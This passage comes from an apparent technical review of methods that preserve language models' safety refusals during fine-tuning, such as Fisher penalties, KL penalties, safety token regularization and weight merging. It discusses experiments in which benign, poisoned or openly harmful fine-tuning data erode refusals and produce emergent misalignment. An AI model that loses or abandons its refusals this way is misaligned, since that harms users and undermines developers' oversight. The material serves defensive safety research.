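*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) addresses the reverse problem, protecting a model's general abilities during safety training, with a schedule that takes less compute. Every K steps, it rebuilds the protected subspace from a few gradients computed on small batches of general examples. Between updates, the stored directions become outdated as the model changes. The same schedule could protect refusals if the batches contained safety examples.

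A-GEM computes a new safety gradient at every step and doesn't use a Fisher matrix. It protects only one direction at a time, but that direction is always current. Frequently updating F also requires safety examples throughout fine-tuning, so the Fisher method loses its main practical advantage over replay.

### Springer and colleagues' experiments

The experiments used estimates of F, so they could not show how well the exact matrix would work. For each weight matrix, the researchers computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers. They used random projection to compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers and built an empirical Fisher matrix from them. The eigenvalues fell steeply for every type of weight matrix and at every depth in the model, which the researchers take as confirmation that sensitivity is low-rank.

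Part of that result was guaranteed, because with only 100 gradients at least 3,996 of the 4,096 eigenvalues had to be zero. The steep drop among the first 100 eigenvalues is evidence of concentration, though Guo and colleagues' results on science questions suggest this need not be specific to safety.

The researchers also prove that F has low rank if a layer's outputs and error signals both lie in the same r-dimensional space. For a d × d weight matrix, the rank is then at most r × d. With r = 10 and d = 4,096, the limit is 40,960. That is small compared with the matrix's 16.8 million weights, but far too large to guarantee that protecting eight or ten directions would be enough.

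The second experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash rated their answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored 1.24 and Llama 1.11.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
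| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Reckless financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

An earlier group had used gradients to pick out the 100 Alpaca examples in the fourth row as likely to weaken safety. The requests and answers themselves were harmless.

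Springer and colleagues call the first three datasets benign, the next three seemingly benign and the last one harmful, and say that these categories led to distinct levels of harm. That is roughly true of Llama under full fine-tuning but not of Qwen, whose harmfulness score rose to 3.42 after training on 100 mathematics problems, close to the 3.98 for openly harmful data. The researchers also say that every fine-tuning run increased harmfulness, but Llama's score fell slightly after LoRA training on summaries or mathematics. Qwen's learning rate was twice Llama's, so its greater loss of safety may be due more to the settings than to the model.

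"Seemingly benign" is also too mild a label for data that teach a model to give dangerous medical and financial advice. Only the selected Alpaca examples in that group were free of harmful content.

### The overlap score

To test whether Fisher information predicts these differences, the researchers calculated an overlap score. They compressed each weight change ΔW with the same random projection R that they had used for the gradients, and then computed

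overlap score = (RΔW)ᵀ F (RΔW)

Apart from the factor of ½, this is the familiar quadratic penalty, computed with a compressed empirical Fisher matrix. Under full fine-tuning, the scores were clearly higher for the bad advice and the openly harmful answers than for the benign datasets. However, the scores for the selected Alpaca examples did not stand out clearly from those for the benign data.

This exception, though only one failure out of seven, matters because the selected examples raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70 under full fine-tuning, more than any other dataset without harmful content. A warning would be most useful for data like this, since a developer can spot openly harmful data by reading it. The score may also have missed a second case. If the mathematics problems had a low overlap on Qwen, as the researchers' description of the benign datasets implies, the score gave no warning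 of a rise in harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42.

Under LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces strong new directions that the original Fisher matrix does not cover, or that curvature matters more when updates have low rank. Either explanation would be a problem for companies that hope to rely on a precomputed Fisher matrix when fine-tuning with LoRA.

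They suspect that noise from the random projection contributed to the Alpaca failure. The noise could be substantial, because compressing two gradients to 4,096 numbers each shifts the cosine between them by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. If the true cosine between an update and a safety gradient is smaller than this, the overlap score will mostly reflect the length of the update. A comparison with plain distance would show how much the Fisher matrix adds.

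Although the researchers present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, calculating it requires ΔW, which is known only after fine-tuning. By then, a developer can test the model on harmful requests directly.

### Does curvature or direct overlap cause the damage?

The experiments tested low-rank sensitivity and the overlap score, but not initial orthogonality or curvature coupling. They also did not measure whether the damage grew as t⁴ over time. Direct overlap between the fine-tuning gradient and safety-sensitive directions is a simpler explanation, and it would make the damage grow as t² from the start.

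Such overlap is plausible because Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main directions of change from alignment training matter more than random ones for both useful and harmful updates. Training on a new task may well change the model along these directions immediately.

Awasthi and colleagues give a theory of direct overlap for models trained with squared error. When a model trains on only a few examples, ordinary gradient descent moves its weights almost entirely within the space spanned by the gradients of its outputs on those examples. If the outputs for other prompts respond to every direction in that space, they have to change too. The researchers prove that

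change on other prompts ≥ c (γr₀/σ)²

Here c is a constant, r₀ is the initial error on the fine-tuning examples, and σ is the largest sensitivity of the model's outputs on those examples. The constant γ is larger when the least influential direction in the space has a stronger effect on the other prompts. The bound weakens as the dataset grows, because a larger space is more likely to contain a direction that hardly affects the other prompts. The experiments supported the theory, but they used linear models and small neural networks, not language models.

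A linear model with two weights shows both the result and its limits. Its output is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and training raises the output for the input (1, 1) from 0 to 1. Gradient descent from zero changes both weights to ½, which also raises the output for (1, 0) to ½. But if projection sets the first entry of each gradient to zero, the weights become (0, 1), so the model fits the new example and its output for (1, 0) stays at zero. As with the theory of curvature, the unwanted change is unavoidable only for ordinary training. Projection can prevent it here because the model can fit the new example by changing only the second weight.

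*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) suggests another cause. It argues that harmless fine-tuning can partly undo earlier training by moving the model along a persistent direction set early in its training. If that direction persists, a fixed projection might block much of the damage, and rotation would matter less.

Curvature coupling would not be hard to measure. Springer and colleagues describe the curvature calculation as prohibitively expensive, and the full matrix ∇g would be. But their condition needs only its product with g, which a developer can approximate from two gradients:

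∇g g ≈ [g(θ* + hg) − g(θ*)] / h

for a small number h. Comparing this product with 100 stored safety gradients would give a Fisher estimate of the acceleration's effect, and comparing g itself with the same gradients would test for direct overlap.

A developer could also save copies of the model during the first steps of training at a constant learning rate and measure their KL divergence from the original on safety prompts. Each time the number of steps doubled, the divergence would grow about fourfold if there were direct overlap and about 16-fold if there were none.

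## Is it better to constrain the model's outputs than its weights?

Constraining outputs seems better when the developer still has safety prompts during fine-tuning. The developer can then directly measure how far the model's answers to those prompts have moved, which a Fisher penalty only estimates. Output constraints are less dependable when they act only on the new task's data, which a customer supplies and may have poisoned.

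### Computing the divergence directly

If θ* is the set of safety-trained weights, the direct version of the penalty is

loss = L_task(θ) + λ × average over safety prompts of KL(P(θ*) ‖ P(θ))

To constrain the outputs, the software runs some safety prompts with stored answers through the model at each training step. It penalizes differences between the model's next-token probabilities and those of the safety-trained model at every position. This method doesn't use a Fisher matrix, so it avoids the errors that come from the diagonal approximation, LoRA factors and the choice of coordinates. The penalty also stays accurate after large weight changes, where the Fisher penalty's quadratic approximation fails.

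In the model with one refusal logit, suppose training has lowered the refusal probability from p to q. The direct penalty pulls the logit back with a gradient of λ(p − q), and the Fisher penalty with a gradient of λp(1 − p)d, where d is the fall in the logit. Starting from p = 0.99, both gradients are about 0.001λ after the logit falls by 0.1. After it falls by 6, the direct penalty's gradient is 0.79λ and the Fisher penalty's is 0.06λ. Both penalties are therefore weak while the model still refuses reliably, but the direct penalty is 13 times as strong as the Fisher penalty once the model has mostly stopped refusing.

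*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines a direct KL penalty with a projection like A-GEM's. Unlike A-GEM, it also adds the safety gradient itself at every step. The team fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3-4B on a mix of film-review sentiment examples and harmful answers, 1,000 in total, with 100 safety examples in reserve. The table shows the results when 20% of the data was harmful. It gives GPU memory use in gigabyte-hours, which are gigabytes multiplied by hours.

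| Method | Unsafe answers | Task accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.1% | 94.4% | 7.3 |
| Lisa | 43.3% | 93.9% | 18.3 |
| Projection, ordinary loss on safety answers | 11.7% | 93.7% | 14.4 |
| Projection, KL penalty | 4.4% | 93.5% | 27.7 |

With plain replay, 32.7% of answers were still unsafe in the same setting. Replay may have done worse partly because the model saw the safety examples less often. Replay mixed 100 of them into the customer's 1,000 examples, while SafeGrad used a batch of them at every step. The safety examples, the harmful training data and the test requests all came from versions of one dataset, BeaverTails, which probably made every method that used safety data look more effective than it otherwise would.

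The KL penalty's advantage was largest when safety data were scarce. With ten safety examples and 10% harmful data, it left 4.6% unsafe answers, against 31.5% for the ordinary loss. A standard identity helps to explain this:

average over the old model's answers of −log P(y | θ) = KL(P(θ*) ‖ P(θ)) + constant

Replaying answers that the old model wrote therefore trains on a noisy estimate of the same penalty. At each position, replay uses only the token in the stored answer. The direct calculation uses the old model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so it gets more information from each example about how the old model behaved.

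### Compute, memory and data

The Fisher penalty takes less compute per step than the direct penalty. It needs a few operations per weight, regardless of how many prompts were used to compute F, whereas the direct penalty needs a forward and backward pass on safety examples at every step. Yi and colleagues found that adding safety batches roughly doubled the compute needed for fine-tuning, and that the KL penalty roughly doubled it again because they ran a separate copy of the old model.

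Much of that second doubling looks avoidable. With LoRA, the software can switch off the trained factors and recover the old model without a second copy. It can also compute the old model's outputs once and store them, which takes much less space than a Fisher diagonal if there are only a few hundred short answers. Twenty examples were enough in Yi and colleagues' experiment, and increasing the number to 200 brought no further gain.

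A direct penalty still trades off against learning the new task. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a stronger safety penalty weakens the guarantee on how well the model learns that task, but the actual drop in performance can be small. When Yi and colleagues raised the weight on safety from 0.5 to 100, task accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.8%, while unsafe answers fell from 4.4% to as low as 3.4%.

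### Which quantity predicts forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared KL divergence with a Fisher-weighted distance, although as predictors of forgetting and not as penalties. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while a Fisher-weighted distance, with F computed on the old task, accounted for 58%. A measure of weight change that used no information about the old task also accounted for 58%.

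This result is awkward for Fisher methods, but it is also odd, because the better predictor came from the *new* task's inputs. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain it. They also didn't include KL divergence on the clothing pictures, which is what F approximates, so the experiment doesn't isolate the error in the approximation.

The link between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker in language models. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments with these models, KL on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and performance losses on other tasks, or about 27% of the variation, and some models with a larger divergence forgot less. Both papers measured general skills. A provider that monitored only KL on a customer's mathematics problems could fail to notice that the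 model had stopped refusing harmful requests.

### Why the choice of prompts matters

Like LwF, a KL penalty computed on a customer's mathematics problems protects refusals only indirectly, and it limits the changes the customer wants. Computing the same penalty on safety prompts constrains refusals directly and has little effect on the mathematics.

With poisoned data, the indirect route can fail badly. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 news-classification examples and 500 harmful ones. They applied the KL penalty to this mixture and then refined it in stages.

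| KL penalty on the training data | Attack success, HarmBench | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 89.9% |
| All tokens | 73.0% | 89.3% |
| 50 safety-related tokens | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| Same tokens, weighted by importance | 51.5% | 89.2% |
| Reference partly without the user's prompt | 10.5% | 88.7% |
| Same, fading later in the answer | 13.5% | 89.1% |

Wang and colleagues compared the safety-trained model with its base version on harmful requests and chose the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most, including "I", "cannot" and "but". The big improvement came when they changed the reference by blending in the old model's predictions from the answer alone, without the request. Their reason was that the old model, given the beginning of a harmful answer, also predicts that the answer will continue, so its probabilities no longer favour refusal.

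That explanation is plausible for most of an answer, but it can't apply to the first token, which has nothing harmful before it. The method's importance weights also make the target favour refusal words more than the old model did, so the fine-tuned model could become more cautious. The researchers did not measure over-refusal.

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* also shows that a KL penalty's effect depends on which prompts it covers. The aim was a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved normally otherwise, and fine-tuning on bad advice with a KL penalty on other subjects produced one. The penalty preserved behaviour on those subjects and left the medical advice free to change. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues) compared seven ways of using a small amount of alignment data. A simple KL penalty on that data beat more sophisticated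 methods, while mixing the data into training was not enough. Every method gave up some ability for better alignment.

### Tests against emergent misalignment

The most detailed comparison of output constraints with safe data concerns emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, a revised version of a 2025 preprint, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets. One contained code with hidden security flaws, and the others contained subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They tried five kinds of defence:

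- **KL penalty:** computed on the fine-tuning data itself, with λ = 0.1.
- **LDIFS:** a penalty on the squared distance between the old and new models' internal activations.
- **Persona vectors:** adding a direction associated with "evil" behaviour to the activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way, and leaving it out afterwards.
- **Inoculation prompting:** telling the model during training that it is a malicious assistant, for the same reason.
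- **Interleaving:** mixing in 5% of ordinary, harmless conversations.

A selective form of interleaving picks conversations to which deliberately misaligned models assign much lower probability than the aligned model does. It excludes refusals because including them made the model's answers to general questions less coherent.

The first four columns of numbers give the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions. "Learned" is the average percentage of misaligned answers within the training subject. Kaczér and colleagues count a high "Learned" value as good because it means the defence did not stop the model from learning its narrow task. "Incoherent" is the average percentage of incoherent answers to general questions.

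| Method | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Learned | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| LDIFS | 3.6 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Persona vectors | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 17.9 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Random safe data | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
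| Selected safe data | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

The KL penalty removed about 92% of the general misalignment and kept answers coherent, but nearly halved what the model learned. Selected safe data removed 95% with no loss of learning. It left far more incoherent answers than the KL penalty did, though fewer than training with no defence.

The best λ depended on the data, as it does for EWC. On code, λ = 0.03 cut general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and only reduced learning from 51.6% to 50.2%. On medical advice, misalignment was still 10.3% with the same λ.

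Selection also mattered less in a larger model. In a model with 32 billion weights and 5% safe data, misalignment was 4.0% on legal advice and 5.7% on security with selected conversations, slightly higher than with random ones. On medical advice, it was 2.5% with the KL penalty and 7.9% with selected data. Selected conversations brought misalignment below 0.5% on all four datasets with 50% safe data, but using that much adds a lot of training.

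The researchers used three tasks to test whether the defences blocked harmless learning. The first was arithmetic with the symbols' meanings swapped, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. The second was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The third was school mathematics, taught by reinforcement learning to a model with three billion weights. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and the arithmetic score is an average over three versions of the task.

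| Method | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.3 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| No defence | 34.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 0.3 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| LDIFS | 34.0 | 39.5 | – |
| Persona vectors | 35.3 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 35.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Random safe data | 33.9 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
| Selected safe data | 35.7 | 40.3 | – |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the swapped symbols, yet it learned Faroese slightly better than it did without a defence. The failure on the symbols is more complete than λ = 0.1 would suggest. By the same reasoning as for LwF, a model that fully fitted the new data should have kept the old meanings only about 9% of the time. The penalty may have slowed learning, used KL in the other direction or been larger relative to the task loss than λ implies. Whatever the cause, the Faroese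 result is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because few customers redefine standard symbols such as the plus sign.

Most of these scores come from single runs, and none of the tests measured refusals of harmful requests. The selected safe data contain no refusals by design, so they might do little to preserve a model's tendency to refuse. The KL penalty added little compute here. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that a training pass takes about nine times as much compute as a forward pass, so the penalty's one extra forward pass adds about 11%.

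### Constraining a few refusal words

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, reduce the output constraint to two or three words. Their method, safety token regularization, was published in April 2026. It takes words from typical refusals ("I", "cannot" and "can't") and penalises changes in their logits:

loss = L_task + λ × average over positions of Σ (z_old − z_now)²

The sum runs over the chosen tokens and the average over the new task's data, so the method needs no safety examples. The researchers trained on Alpaca, using LoRA with rank 32. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers was 31.7% with ordinary LoRA, 0.6% when they constrained "cannot" and 0.0% when they constrained "I". For an 8B Llama 3 model, constraining either word lowered the rate from 14.5% to 1.5%, about what it was before fine-tuning.

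The researchers also trained the models on 100 openly harmful examples. Ordinary LoRA raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 62.3%, while constraining either "I" or "cannot" kept it at 0%. Llama 3's rate started at 12.7% in this test and rose to 47.3% with ordinary LoRA, but was 4.0% with both words constrained. However, the researchers generally set λ higher for high-risk datasets, and a provider may not know that a customer's data are harmful.

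It isn't obvious why the method works, because a token's probability can change even when its logit is held constant. Suppose "I" has a logit of 10 and "Sure" has 5, so "I" gets 99.3% of their combined probability. If fine-tuning raises "Sure" to 15, the share of "I" falls to 0.7% with no penalty. Bach and Tran also found that constraining randomly chosen tokens made the model safer, and they say the reason is uncertain. Perhaps fixing any logits limits changes to the internal states that all tokens share, in which case the refusal words would matter less than the method's name suggests.

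The constraint hardly affected learning, but it slowed training. On Alpaca, held-out loss rose from 0.79 to 0.81 at the stronger of two settings, and each training step took 581 milliseconds instead of 435. Bach and Tran acknowledge that token-level constraints may not be enough for comprehensive safety. As they also acknowledge, their method ties the fine-tuned model to whatever safety behaviour the old model had, so a developer with new safety requirements would need another method.

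### Averaging the old and new weights

The cheapest alternative goes back to the weights. Farn, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tune a model in the ordinary way and then mix it with the original:

θ_merged = (1 − m) θ_old + m θ_new

The method needs no safety data, Fisher matrix or further training. A developer tries values of m from 0.1 to 0.9 and keeps the one that does best on the new task. With LoRA, the developer only has to multiply the weight update BA by m.

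A quadratic approximation shows why merging can work so well. Shrinking the weight change Δ to a fraction m of its size multiplies the safety damage, ½ΔᵀFΔ, by m². If the task loss is also quadratic around the new weights, the merged model loses only (1 − m)² of the task improvement. At m = 0.5, it keeps three-quarters of the improvement with a quarter of the damage. But merging shrinks every weight's change by the same factor. In the earlier two-weight example, it gives the same result as the uniform penalty, with more than twice EWC's safety damage for the same task loss.

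Farn and colleagues tested three models on four benign tasks, with three training runs for each. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. HEx-PHI is the set of 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments. The medical and tool-use scores measure similarity to reference answers.

| Task | AdvBench, fine-tuned | AdvBench, merged | HEx-PHI, fine-tuned | HEx-PHI, merged | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, merged |
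|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 4.3% | 0.6% | 12.4% | 6.4% | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| Medical answers | 30.1% | 0.3% | 38.9% | 4.1% | 57.1 | 57.4 |
| Code | 2.3% | 0.7% | 11.7% | 4.3% | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| Tool use | 0.8% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 89.9 | 92.7 |

Merging improved the task score every time, so fine-tuning had probably changed the models more than the tasks required. Safety improved less elsewhere, as Gemma-2-2B had lost little safety to begin with, and Qwen2.5-7B's HEx-PHI rate on medical answers fell only from 12.4% to 11.1%.

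Farn and colleagues used only benign fine-tuning data, models with up to nine billion weights and plain harmful requests. Poisoned data would be a harder test, because the merged model keeps a fraction m of what was learned from the harmful examples. They also chose m by task performance alone, which doesn't show whether the best m for the task is still too high for safety. A developer could check this with even a few harmful requests.

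### When the safety data cannot be shared

A Fisher penalty has a clearer advantage when the developer can't share the safety prompts. The prompts might describe dangerous biology in detail or come from private conversations. The developer could compute the Fisher values internally and give them to customers along with the weights. Those values could also average over far more prompts than a customer could practically run at every training step.

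The Fisher penalty needs no safety data during fine-tuning, but this is an advantage only for behaviour that public prompts don't cover. A customer who has the safety-trained model can run public harmful requests through it, record its outputs and use them in a direct KL penalty. Several other methods also need no safety data during fine-tuning, including weight merging, safety token regularization and a KL penalty on the customer's own data.

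No published study seems to have tested this case. The closest is Alssum and colleagues' comparison, in which EWC and LwF both worked without stored safety examples, and LwF kept the model much safer than EWC did on mathematics and code. Their version of LwF matched the model's last internal states on the customer's data rather than its output probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show how well a KL penalty would work. Kaczér, Farn, and Bach and Tran did not include EWC in their main comparisons. A useful test would compute F on a set of harmful prompts withheld from whoever does the fine-tuning, then compare EWC with merging, at the same task performance, on the kinds of harm that only those prompts cover.
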